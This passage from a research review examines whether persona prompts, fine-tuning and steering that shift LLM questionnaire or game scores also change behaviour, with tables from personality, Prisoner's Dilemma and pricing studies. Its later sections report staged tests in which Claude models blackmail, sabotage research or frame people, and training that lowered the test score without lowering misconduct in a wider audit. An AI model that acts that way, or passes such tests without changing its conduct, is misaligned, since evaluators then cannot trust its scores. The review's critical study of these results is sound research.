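Liu and colleagues next prompted each trained variant toward the opposite preference. They compared its responses with those of the unprompted base model, and called the result "retained" if the variant still differed from the base model in the trained direction. By this rule, 73.9% of 138 comparisons were retained and 26.1% reversed.

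The rule can mislead in both directions, because the prompt would have changed the base model too. In the transport task, Thinking training barely changed how often Llama 3.2 3B chose the faster route (31.9% before training, 32.4% after). Under the Feeling prompt, the trained model chose it 100% of the time, which counts as retained, but the base model also chose it 100% of the time under that prompt. On indirect replies, Feeling training raised Qwen2.5 7B's "unclear" answers from 64.4% to 67.1%. Under the Thinking prompt, the trained model's rate was 38.4%, which counts as reversed. But the base model's rate under that prompt was 35.2%, so the training still added about 3 points. The rule also counts cases with no change as retained, and these make up about a quarter of all retained cases.

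A fairer test compares the trained variant with the base model under the same opposing prompt. Training had changed the response in about 114 of the 138 cases, and in 93 of those (82%) the variant still differed from the base model in the original direction. Among the interpretation tasks, this held in 41 of 42 cases. The trained change looks more durable on this test than Liu and colleagues' own figure suggests. However, many of the remaining differences are small, and the researchers did not test them for significance.

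### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models probably isn't the reason, since both studies included Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The most obvious difference is that Han and colleagues used prompts, while Liu and colleagues mainly used training. Liu and colleagues also prompted their untrained models, so their results show what prompts do on the same tasks.

The prompts changed decisions a great deal, but often in ways that had little to do with the preference they named. Across the four tasks above and all four models, the Thinking and Feeling prompts moved decisions in the same direction in 9 of 16 cases, whereas training towards Thinking and training towards Feeling moved them in opposite directions in 13 of 16. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, either prompt cut the choice of the more variable lottery from 54.5% to about 23%. Both prompts also tell the model to apply the preference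 silently and follow the output format exactly, and this shared wording may account for much of the change. The comparison lacks a neutral prompt with the same instruction, which would show how much.

The same prompt also raised a behaviour in some models and lowered it in others. The Feeling prompt changed how often a model asked for more information by −15 points in Llama 3.2 3B, +42 in Llama 3.1 8B, +4 in Qwen2.5 3B and −12 in Qwen2.5 7B. Because the average is only +5, an analysis that pools models, as Han and colleagues' does, would show little effect here even though several of the individual effects are large.

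The two studies also set different standards for success. Han and colleagues tested whether two links from human psychology appeared in the expected direction. Liu and colleagues looked at 18 versions of their tasks, mostly without a prediction, and counted a difference in either direction as an influence of personality. A search that wide will turn up more effects. Correcting for multiple tests guards against chance findings, but a difference that wasn't predicted still doesn't count as a successful prediction.

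Evidence from unaltered models suggests that questionnaire scores can fail to predict behaviour even when the task is closer to the questionnaire than Han and colleagues' card game was to a broad trait. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) derived its scenarios directly from questionnaire statements and still found that models' self-reports often failed to predict how they ranked in the scenarios. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 new items about habits typical of language models instead of human traits, such as refusing too often or elaborating without being asked, but self-report and behaviour agreed only on verbosity. Both studies compare different models, so a questionnaire might still do better among variants of a single model.

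### Do larger score shifts bring larger changes in behaviour?

If questionnaire scores are useful, variants whose scores move further should also act more differently. We can test this with Liu and colleagues' results, because their prompts moved questionnaire scores two to six times as far as their training did. The table gives the difference between the Feeling and Thinking versions of each model, in percentage points. It leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which has no questionnaire results under prompts.

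| Feeling minus Thinking | Llama 3.2 3B, trained | Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | Qwen2.5 3B, trained | Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | Qwen2.5 7B, trained | Qwen2.5 7B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Feeling answers on the questionnaire** | +43.5 | +84.8 | +23.9 | +80.5 | +15.2 | +93.5 |
| **Chooses the machine with less evidence** | −52.9 | −15.2 | −17.5 | −10.4 | −6.9 | −14.2 |
| **Chooses the more variable lottery** | +19.1 | +0.1 | +7.7 | +2.5 | −0.9 | −4.8 |
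| **Asks for more information** | +68.9 | −4.2 | +10.1 | +16.8 | +3.4 | +41.2 |
| **Accepts a travel proposal** | −20.2 | +13.8 | −1.4 | −3.5 | −2.1 | −16.0 |

In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompts produced twice the gap in questionnaire scores but smaller gaps in all four decisions, and two of those gaps changed sign. In Qwen2.5 7B, the larger questionnaire gap came with larger gaps in all four decisions, in the same direction as before. The results for Qwen2.5 3B fell between these two. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, prompts changed decisions less per point of questionnaire score.

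Liu and colleagues report questionnaire answers and decisions for seven versions of each model, which allows a stricter test. The versions are the base model, its two trained variants, the base model under each prompt, and each trained variant under the opposing prompt. The next table shows how the share of Feeling answers correlates with each decision across the same three models. The correlations use each version's difference from its own model's average, so they reflect only differences between versions of the same model.

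| Correlation of Feeling answers with | Base and trained variants only | All seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the machine with less evidence** | −0.90 | −0.39 |
| **Choosing the more variable lottery** | +0.87 | +0.04 |
| **Asking for more information** | +0.85 | +0.27 |
| **Accepting a travel proposal** | −0.89 | +0.03 |

The correlations in the first column make the questionnaire look more predictive than it is. With only three versions per model, the correlation is bound to be high whenever the two trained variants have moved in opposite directions from the base model, and Llama 3.2 3B's large shifts dominate the result. Even so, the drop between the columns is large. Across all seven versions, the questionnaire explains about 15% of the within-model variation in machine choice, 7% in asking for information and almost none in the other two decisions.

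Questionnaire scores can be badly misleading about behaviour, as one version of Llama 3.2 3B shows. Under a Thinking prompt, the Feeling variant gave only 10.9% Feeling answers, compared with 63.0% for the base model. It still asked for more information 56.3% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the base model, although the behaviour of the trained variants suggests that a model with such a low Feeling score would ask few questions. The prompt changed the questionnaire answers but left much of the trained behaviour in place.

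The size of a trained shift in questionnaire score is also only a rough guide to how much behavior shifts when comparing different models. Training produced a slightly smaller questionnaire gap in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen2.5 3B (19.6 points versus 23.9), but about twice the gap in machine choice.

The relationship can be much tighter when the score comes from behaviour, as it was between topics in Mukherjee and colleagues' tests of unsafe advice. But the slope depended on which layers they trained, so even with a behavioural score, a prediction made for one kind of alteration may not hold for another.

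### Does a disposition measure add to capability?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure added prediction. They prompted model variants to be diffident, neutral or inclined to overreach (answer beyond their knowledge), and the gain of about 0.02 in AUROC mentioned earlier is an average over these variants. They also trained classifiers with three further ratings of each question, for risk, extraversion and a preference for red or blue.

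| Average AUROC | Diffident variants | Neutral variants | Overreaching variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **18 ability ratings** | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.670 |
| **With the overreach rating** | 0.703 | 0.689 | 0.689 |
| **With all four disposition ratings** | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.689 |

The overreach rating improved prediction in 18 of the 27 variants and made it worse in 8. The largest gain was 0.049, for the overreaching variant of Gemma 3. Using all four ratings was no better on average than using the overreach rating alone, and in the diffident variants it eliminated most of the gain.

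These ratings describe the questions, so the gains don't test the variant's own disposition score. If the altered disposition were driving the improvement, the overreach rating should help more in the variants pushed to an extreme, where the wrong disposition causes the most wrong answers. It helped by 0.017 and 0.019 in those variants and by 0.016 in the neutral ones. The manipulation generally worked. For overreach, the level specified in the prompt correlated at 0.89 or more with the level measured on a separate set of questions in all but one model.

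Researchers could test whether a model's disposition score predicts its answers by training a classifier on several variants of one base model, with each variant's measured disposition as an input, and having it predict the answers of a variant it had not seen. They would then measure how much better it predicts than a classifier given only the question ratings and the variant's capability score. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have most of the necessary data, since they estimated a disposition for every variant on one set of questions and collected its answers on another.

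### Choosing personas by what they do

Personas can also be calibrated on behaviour instead of a questionnaire. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) did this for risk-taking with Llama 3.3 70B. An agent repeatedly chooses one of nine numbered locations. Choosing location x earns x² points, but a predator is more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and the agent loses 10 points if attacked. The agent has to learn the danger from experience.

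To measure an agent's attitude to risk, they fitted its choices to a formula for the value of each location:

value = p · r^θ − (1 − p) · 10^θ

Here p is the learned chance of not being attacked and r is the reward. The agent maximises expected points when θ = 1, avoids risk when θ is below 1, and seeks risk when θ is above 1. Okada and colleagues tried eight personas with 50 agents each, and every agent played 120 rounds alone. They kept three personas, with average θ of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40. The average for people in the same task was 0.74.

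A persona's wording was a poor predictor of how cautious its agents would be. The two openly cautious personas made every agent stay at location 1 in every round, so they couldn't be used to study degrees of caution. In the persona that Okada and colleagues ended up using as "averse", the model is told that the best choice has the highest average payoff and that it should weigh gains and losses evenly. That describes a risk-neutral agent, but the persona's agents were far more cautious than the average person. Researchers who had labelled these personas by their text, or by a questionnaire that the model answered in line with the text, would have misjudged how cautious the agents were.

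The results also show that a prompt can strongly change risk-taking in a model that Han and colleagues tested. Agents with the risky persona chose location 7.2 on average, and those with the averse persona chose 3.1. Han and colleagues' persona described self-regulation, which in people goes with taking fewer risks, whereas these personas state an attitude to risk and what the agent intends to do when a choice involves it. In a small pilot with ten agents per level, personas written in Big Five terms covered a narrower range of θ (0.07 to 0.92) than personas written as intentions (0.00 to 1.34). Okada and colleagues cite *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* as evidence that questions about a specific behaviour are also better than questions about broad traits at predicting what models do. The drawback of a persona written as intentions is that it comes close to telling the model how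 to play.

The agents' choices when playing alone also predicted their choices in a second task. Two agents played 60 further rounds together, each choosing a location, and the outcome depended on the midpoint between them. In all four pairings of personas, the pair's average choice stayed within half a step of what the two had averaged alone. For two risky agents, for example, the average went from 7.2 to 6.9. The forecast was good but easy, because the tasks were nearly identical and the agents could see a full record of their own earlier choices, which they may have just continued.

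The agents' self-ratings were less informative. After each paired round, an agent rated its own share of the credit or blame. People who claimed more credit than blame also gave less weight to their partner's preferences when choosing. This link was weaker among the agents (a correlation of −0.15, against −0.25 in people) and disappeared after controlling for the distance between the partners' choices.

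### How little of this comes from long tasks

None of these studies gave an altered model a questionnaire and then had it carry out a long task with tools. Han and colleagues used single decisions or pairs of answers, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used separate questions. They expect dispositions to matter more in long and social tasks, but leave those to future work. Okada and colleagues' agents played 180 rounds, but each round required little more than picking a number. The program also sent the persona again with every request, so it could not fade as it might in a long conversation.

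Liu and colleagues' longest task was a negotiation in which a program made offers and the model could respond up to three times. At its first response, the Feeling variant of Qwen2.5 3B walked away in 15.0% of negotiations, the base model in 1.5% and the Thinking variant in almost none. By the end, the Feeling variant had walked away in 48.2%, the base model in 7.4% and the Thinking variant in 0.3%. Measuring only the first response would have understated the gap between the two variants by a factor of three. In the other three models, hardly any version walked away. Liu and colleagues also tested scenarios about films and travel plans with a second turn of feedback, but wrote only two versions of each scenario, and none of the 72 comparisons was significant.

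## What happens in games when cooperativeness is turned up or down?

Steering a model towards altruism or agreeableness usually makes it more generous or more cooperative in simple games. It is less clear what has changed inside the model. Some of the change shows up in the model's explanations but not in its choices, and some may depend on the word "Cooperate" appearing in the prompt. There is very little evidence on whether a game score predicts how the model behaves in a different task.

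Three games come up repeatedly. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the *dictator game*, one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In the *trust game*, one player sends money to another, the amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back.

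### Generous choices and generous words

Sun and Zhang tested their altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B in six games, each played once with an anonymous partner. Without steering, the model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 in the dictator game. At a dose of β = 3, it gave away up to $55. It also offered more in the ultimatum game, where the partner can reject the split and leave both players with nothing. The dictator game is clearer evidence of altruism, because a larger ultimatum offer may only reflect caution about being rejected.

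The model's explanations changed along with its choices. In the dictator game, the word "kind" appeared about once per reply at β = 3 and almost never without steering. Steering away from altruism produced more mentions of "utility", but gifts fell only slightly as β decreased to −2, then rose again at more negative values. Stronger steering away from altruism therefore doesn't guarantee a less generous model.

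The model's words and choices diverged further in the apology game, where it has cost its partner $100 and decides how much to pay back. Between β = 0 and β = 5, GPT-4.1-mini's altruism ratings of the replies tripled, while the payments rose by only half. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks because payments could not exceed $100, so they could triple only if they started at $33 or less. Also, β = 5 is in the range where replies start to lose coherence.

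Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness and tested it in eight situations, most of which involved a partner who had behaved badly. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game but made the choices less forgiving in several, so a researcher who had only the ratings would have predicted the wrong direction of change in those games. They included trust games with a partner who had earlier returned nothing, and a game in which the model could pay $5 to take $15 from a partner who had taken too much. In the trust games, the strongly steered model's responses mentioned rebuilding confidence, and it sent around $30 as a careful first step. The unsteered model's responses tended to express sympathy for the partner and focus on what the model might gain by investing.

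The amount a player sends in a trust game also depends on what it expects to get back. Sun and Zhang built separate vectors for expectations of others and had the model predict its partner's moves. These vectors changed the predictions more than the vectors for the model's own altruism or forgiveness did. A variant may send more money because it cares more about its partner or because it expects a better return, and asking it to predict the partner's move helps distinguish the two.

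GPT-4.1-mini also extracted the model's choice from each reply, so one judge produced both measures. Finding a dollar amount is easier than rating altruism, so this probably did little harm at moderate doses. At high doses, the stated reasons sometimes contradict the final choice, and the recorded choice then depends on which one the judge counts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two measures were already barely separate because the judge rated defection itself as unaltruistic. Researchers can avoid the problem by requiring the choice in a fixed format that ordinary software can read.

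### Kindness or a failure to follow the game?

A model that cooperates more may also be easier to exploit. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, steered Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, up and down on each of the Big Five traits. The steered model then played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Payoffs were years in prison, so lower was better. Each player served 1 year if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector served no time and the cooperator served 5 years.

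Some opponents always cooperated, some always defected and some moved at random. In another version, where the players announced their moves before making them, an "altruistic" opponent played whatever move the model had announced and a "selfish" one always defected. The table gives median rates.

| | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates with an opponent that always defects** | 0.00 | 0.44 |
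| **Defects after a random opponent defects** | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| **Cooperates when a random opponent returns to cooperation** | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| **Announces one move and plays the other, altruistic opponent** | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| **Announces one move and plays the other, selfish opponent** | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Steering towards agreeableness also cut unprovoked defection to a median of zero against an opponent that always cooperated. When two agreeable copies played each other, they served 60% fewer years in total than two unsteered copies. A pair can serve between 20 and 60 years over ten rounds, so the agreeable pair must have served no more than 24 and cooperated almost constantly. But agreeable players consistently served longer sentences than their opponents.

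The drop in lying may result from the increase in cooperation rather than a separate improvement in honesty, since a player that announces "cooperate" and then cooperates in every round never lies. Ong and colleagues also used only one steering strength and one set of payoffs, and they report no control with a random vector.

A kind enough player would cooperate with a constant defector on purpose, not by mistake. Suppose a player tries to minimise its own years in prison plus w times its partner's. Against a defector, the total is 5 if the player cooperates and 3 + 3w if it defects, so cooperating is better when w is above 2/3. Against a cooperator, the total is 1 + w if the player cooperates and 5w if it defects, so cooperating is better when w is above 1/4. A moderately kind player, with w between 1/4 and 2/3, therefore cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, while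 a very kind player, with w above 2/3, cooperates with both.

Ong and colleagues didn't test whether the steered model understood the game. It wasn't just repeating one word, since it cooperated after about 75% of a random opponent's defections but in only 44% of rounds against a constant defector. However, their sample replies contain errors about the payoffs. One agreeable reply describes the risk of betrayal as an extra year in prison, when being betrayed adds four years compared with mutual cooperation. A reply steered towards conscientiousness calls a five-year sentence favourable for the prisoner who serves it. The unsteered model made mistakes too, so the confusion didn't begin with steering, though steering may have made it worse. In one case, the unsteered model expected to serve a year for defecting against a cooperator, when it would serve none.

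#### Tests that would tell

A short test, given while the steering is still on, could show whether the model still understands the game. It would ask for both players' prison sentences in each of the four outcomes. The base model should take the test too, since it also made mistakes.

A model that states the payoffs correctly may still ignore them when it plays. A stronger test changes the game so that kindness and confusion lead to different moves. For example, a partner that defects could get a 3-year sentence whatever the model does. Cooperating with a defector then adds two years to the model's own sentence and helps nobody.

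| Change to the game | Kind player that follows the payoffs | Player drawn to the word "cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperating with a defector no longer helps the defector** | Stops cooperating with a constant defector | Keeps cooperating |
| **The two labels are swapped** | Chooses "defect", now the helpful move | Chooses "cooperate", now the harmful move |
| **Both moves get neutral labels** | Still chooses the helpful move | Has no consistent preference for it |

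### When the label produces the score

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) includes both a version of the neutral-label test and one of the smoothest dose curves in this literature, which makes the contrast between the two results useful.

Steering Llama-3-8B with a single direction changed the probability it gave to "Cooperate" as its next word in prompts with an invented history of play. The probability was 0.39 without steering, 0.005 at a steering strength of −5, 0.51 at +5, 0.82 at +10 and 0.97 at +15, although the text was visibly worse by +10. *Clamping* gave a cleaner result. It replaces the activation's component along the direction with a fixed value, here at one layer and only at the last position in the prompt. Across twenty values, the probability of cooperation rose at every step, from 0 to 0.93,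 and the text stayed fluent. These measurements don't include choices in games that the steered model played through.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also told unaltered models to maximise their own payoff and had them play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. They then changed the wording but kept the structure of the game. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
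|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma** | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **No name; moves still "Cooperate" and "Defect"** | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Also with every payoff doubled plus one** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| **Moves called "Circle" and "Square"** | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost always when one move was called "Cooperate", but about half the time or less when the labels were neutral. In six other dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The smallest model's defection depended just as much on wording, since removing the name of the game raised its cooperation rate from 2% to 51%.

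A variant can therefore score higher in the named game because it has a stronger bias towards a word. That would be a poor guide to its behaviour in agent tasks, where nobody labels one option "Cooperate". A model that already cooperates 100% of the time also can't score any higher in the named game, so the game could miss a real increase in cooperativeness. Researchers should give the moves neutral labels, assign those labels at random, vary the payoffs, and count only the change in behaviour that remains under these conditions. Word bias is less of a problem for Sun and Zhang's dollar amounts, but Ong and colleagues' instructions use both words throughout.

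The steering direction doesn't look like general cooperativeness either. In the stag hunt, the cooperative choice is to hunt stag, which earns two players 4 each if both do it but earns a lone stag hunter nothing. Hunting hare earns 3 whatever the other player does. The dose that made Llama-3-8B more likely to choose "Cooperate" in the Prisoner's Dilemma also made it more likely to choose hare, whereas a direction for general cooperativeness should have made it more likely to choose stag. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos reasonably take the shift toward hare as evidence that the direction does more than encode the word "Defect".

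The original direction was also hard to find again. Three new extractions gave vectors that nearly matched each other but were almost at right angles to the original. The new vectors could steer the model at high doses, but clamping along them never raised the probability of cooperation much above one half. Repeating the procedure with new prompts might therefore produce a different manipulation under the same name.

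The study also suggests that researchers can't assume the base model understands an unfamiliar game. In 48 random games with neutral labels, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos counted how often play came close to an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. The rate was 42% for Qwen2.5 72B, 17% for Qwen2.5 32B, 8% for Llama-3 8B and 0% for Llama-3 70B. Kindness can lead a player away from equilibrium, but in some of these games a model also kept losing to an opponent that never changed its move, which kindness hardly explains.

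### Does a game score predict conduct in another task?

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, by Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a full test. They altered GPT-4o, scored the variants in games, and then had them set prices as competing firms over 300 rounds.

They made two variants by supervised fine-tuning, each on 400 worked examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. The moves had neutral names such as "LEFT" and "WEST". The self-interested variant learned to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral variant learned to maximise an average of two quantities:

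value = ½ · (own payoff, given the partner's expected move) + ½ · (own payoff if the partner followed the same strategy)

Persona prompts describing the same two characters had both left cooperation high. Fine-tuning separated the variants much better, but mainly in how they responded to a partner. All three models cooperated at least 97% of the time when they moved first.

In the pricing task, two copies of the same model sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Two firms that each maximise profit in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed protecting long-run profit, which encourages high prices, and the other pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds.

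| | Unaltered GPT-4o | Self-interested variant | Moral variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates after the partner has cooperated** | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| **Returns money in the trust game** | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| **Price when the prompt stresses long-run profit** | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| **Price when the prompt stresses undercutting** | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The price order predicted from the game scores depends on whether a cooperative firm helps its rival or its customers. If it helps its rival by keeping prices up, the unaltered model should charge the most, followed by the moral variant and then the self-interested one. If it helps its customers, the order should be reversed. Under both prompts, the unaltered model charged the most, followed by the self-interested variant and then the moral one, which fits neither prediction.

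Lu and colleagues describe the moral variant's low prices as consistent with its moral preferences, but the formula for those preferences implies higher prices. It counts only the firm's own payoff, not its customers', and a firm that imagines its rival copying its price has a reason to charge more. Solving a single round of the pricing game gives a price of about 1.71 for two firms that follow the formula, compared with 1.47 for two self-interested firms. The moral variant charged less than the self-interested one under both prompts, so training changed its behaviour without instilling the intended preference. It could also have charged less because it was bad at setting prices. Accuracy on short factual questions stayed close to the base model's, but that doesn't test whether a variant can find the most profitable price.

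Three models are too few to estimate how well a score predicts anything, and each pair of identical models had only three runs per prompt. Both fine-tuned variants charged less than the base model. This may be an effect of fine-tuning in general, but there was no control variant to check. The prompt also affected prices more than the training did. Switching prompts changed a model's price by 0.20 to 0.31, while the three models were never more than 0.20 apart under the same prompt.

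Lu and colleagues also asked the models about self-driving cars. The self-interested variant rated its willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 87.5 out of 100 with a coworker aboard and 20 with a family member aboard, while the moral variant stayed near 66 in both cases. The self-interested variant also gave a car that protects its passengers a 0 with a family member aboard, so its lower rating for the first car probably doesn't reflect a preference for family. These are stated preferences in single answers, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would act.

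#### From one decision to many

A model's cooperativeness in a single decision may not carry over to repeated play of the same game. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared successive training stages of seven open model families. In single decisions in a public goods game, versions trained on preferences or rewards contributed 8.6 percentage points more than earlier versions trained only on demonstrations, but they contributed 0.8 points less when copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must pay a cost for everyone to benefit, their lead of 2.7 points in single decisions became a deficit of 7.3 in repeated play, and the shift was in the same direction in all seven families. Results were less consistent in most of the other games, and in the trust game the average shift was in the opposite direction.

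The comparison shows that a test of one decision can put two versions of a model in the wrong order for repeated play. It isn't a controlled manipulation, because the training stages weren't designed to change cooperativeness and differ in many other ways. The length of the visible history also affects cooperation, which is relevant to agents on long tasks because they usually have a long history available. When Liu, Du and colleagues extended the visible history from 2 rounds to 40, average cooperation fell by 8 points in the versions trained on demonstrations and by 11 in the later versions, but by only 1 in the models without either kind of training.

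How much a model cooperates also depends on its partner. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's named game, the larger models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with each other. When paired with Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected, they soon almost always defected too. A 100% cooperation rate between copies is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a mixed team.

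#### What nobody has tested

Studies of unaltered models don't show whether altering a model's cooperativeness would change its behaviour outside games. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) links models' behaviour in games to how well teams of them do scientific work, and reports that earlier game studies had not tested such a link. This is some support for using game scores to predict behaviour elsewhere, but the study didn't turn cooperativeness up or down in one model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Affonso (2026), found cooperation rates across 25 models ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that these tendencies determine how cooperative the models' economic interactions are, but the experiments measured only behaviour in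 games.

No study described here makes many variants of one model that differ in cooperativeness, scores them in a game, and checks whether the scores predict how the variants negotiate, share resources or work in a team. The pricing experiment comes closest, but it had only three models, and their order was wrong. The information-sharing task that Yadav and colleagues built would be a good place to start, because it can distinguish unwillingness to help from poor execution.

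## Can the score change while the disposition does not?

Yes. A persona prompt can give the model the answers to a questionnaire, and training can teach it to describe itself differently or to pass scenarios like those in the test. Researchers can easily miss this because they often use the same score for their *manipulation check*, the test of whether the manipulation changed the intended disposition.

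Suppose a prompt raises a model's cooperativeness score by 20 points, but only 4 of those points reflect a real change in disposition and the other 16 come from the model repeating its instructions. If each real point adds half a point of cooperative behaviour, that behaviour rises by 2 points. Dividing this by the 20-point rise in the score gives an effect of 0.1 per point, when the disposition's true effect is 0.5. The score therefore makes the prompt's effect on the disposition look much larger than it is, and the disposition's effect on behaviour look much smaller.

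### Prompts that contain the answers

A model can do well on a questionnaire by matching its answers to the words of a persona prompt, as may have happened with the Myers-Briggs prompts described earlier. One template from Han and colleagues makes this especially easy because it puts the persona text directly before each statement the model rates.

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira et al., 2026) used an extreme version of this design, though not to study agents. It gave five models 826 completed copies of a 24-question personality questionnaire and had them write a description of a person to fit each one. The models then answered the same questionnaire in character, and their answers largely reproduced the original traits. The descriptions therefore preserved the information in the questionnaires, but the result would be the same if the personas had no effect on behaviour. The models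 also answered a second questionnaire as some of the personas, which is a better check but still relies on self-description.

Models also seem to respond to cues about what a questionnaire is measuring. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models gave to prewritten replies to real user queries. Ratings from 681 people had linked those replies to traits and values. Two Big Five questionnaires ranked a model's traits in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between questionnaire rankings and reply probabilities was only 0.26 for one questionnaire and 0.11 for the other. When Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, models answered items about the same trait less consistently.

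Prompts that assigned the models a demographic identity moved their questionnaire answers in the directions seen in people, but the reply probabilities did not shift to match. Those prompts didn't name a trait, so they are only indirect evidence about personas that do. Reply probabilities are also an imperfect measure of behaviour, since a model writing its own reply might say something quite different.

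### Training that describes the model

Training can contaminate a questionnaire in the same way when the training texts describe the model's character. The pipeline behind the Big Five adapters, for example, ends with the model writing about itself in its new character, which is close to answering a questionnaire. A variant might learn the description without changing how it acts.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, a text that sets out how the company wants Claude to think and behave. They were concerned that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting it. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave more fitting answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often in a staged test. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had partly absorbed the content.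 But the models also differed in how much text they had trained on, which could have improved all three results.

The models' answers also depended on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model in general use. A model can evidently learn how a character is supposed to answer without fully giving those answers as its own, so a questionnaire may partly measure what the model has learned about the character.

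### One definition for the manipulation and the test

Steering studies often use the same definition of a trait to change the model and to score the change. In *PERSONA*, software uses a trait description to write the test questions, the scoring rubric and the prompts for finding the steering vector. If a description of agreeableness is mostly about warm language, the vector will make the model sound warm and the judge will score it as more agreeable, whether or not it has become more willing to compromise. The vectors still worked well when other language models wrote the steering prompts, so the results are less likely to depend on one model's phrasing. But this doesn't test whether the description captures the trait well.

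An internal measurement may also change while the disposition does not. Adding a vector automatically raises the projection onto it. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* also reports that models encode the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. The same projection may therefore mean something different in the base model than in a variant with a persona prompt.

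### Training on cases like the test

Scores based on actions can be misleading too, as Kutasov and colleagues found when they tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in staged ethical dilemmas. The test gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. The score was the average rate of misconduct across three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

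They first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 replies that avoided the unethical option. To get better replies, they then added an instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed it before training. In a third dataset, which was much less like the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice without acting itself.

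| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| **None added** | – | 22% |
| **Cases like the test, with good conduct** | 30 million | 15% |
| **Cases like the test, with good conduct and reasons for it** | about 30 million | about 3% |
| **More cases with reasons** | about 85 million | about 1% |
| **Advice to users on ethical dilemmas** | 3 million | about 1% |

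The last two variants had the same test score, but they behaved differently in an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran on a wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in the audit, while the variant trained on advice had the best overall result. A researcher with only the test score would have concluded that both kinds of training changed the model's general disposition equally.

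Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on scenarios of this kind before releasing it, and it almost never blackmailed in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

Training on cases unlike the test isn't enough to produce a broad change. In the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misconduct on the test rose from about 1% to 19%. The first dataset resembled the test but lowered misconduct by only 7 points, so similarity doesn't guarantee a large improvement either.

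In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't written to target blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention the test scenarios, so this improvement is better evidence of a changed disposition than a higher score on questions about the constitution would be. In experiments on a smaller Claude model, the benefits of constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

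### Self-reports that follow unnamed training

Some self-reports do change with a trained disposition, even when the training never describes it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to choose consistently between risky and safe options. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the training examples covered many situations and never labelled either option as risky or safe. Models trained on the risky choices still described themselves as risk-seeking, a description they couldn't have copied from those examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model is asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries and answers "Risk-seeking".

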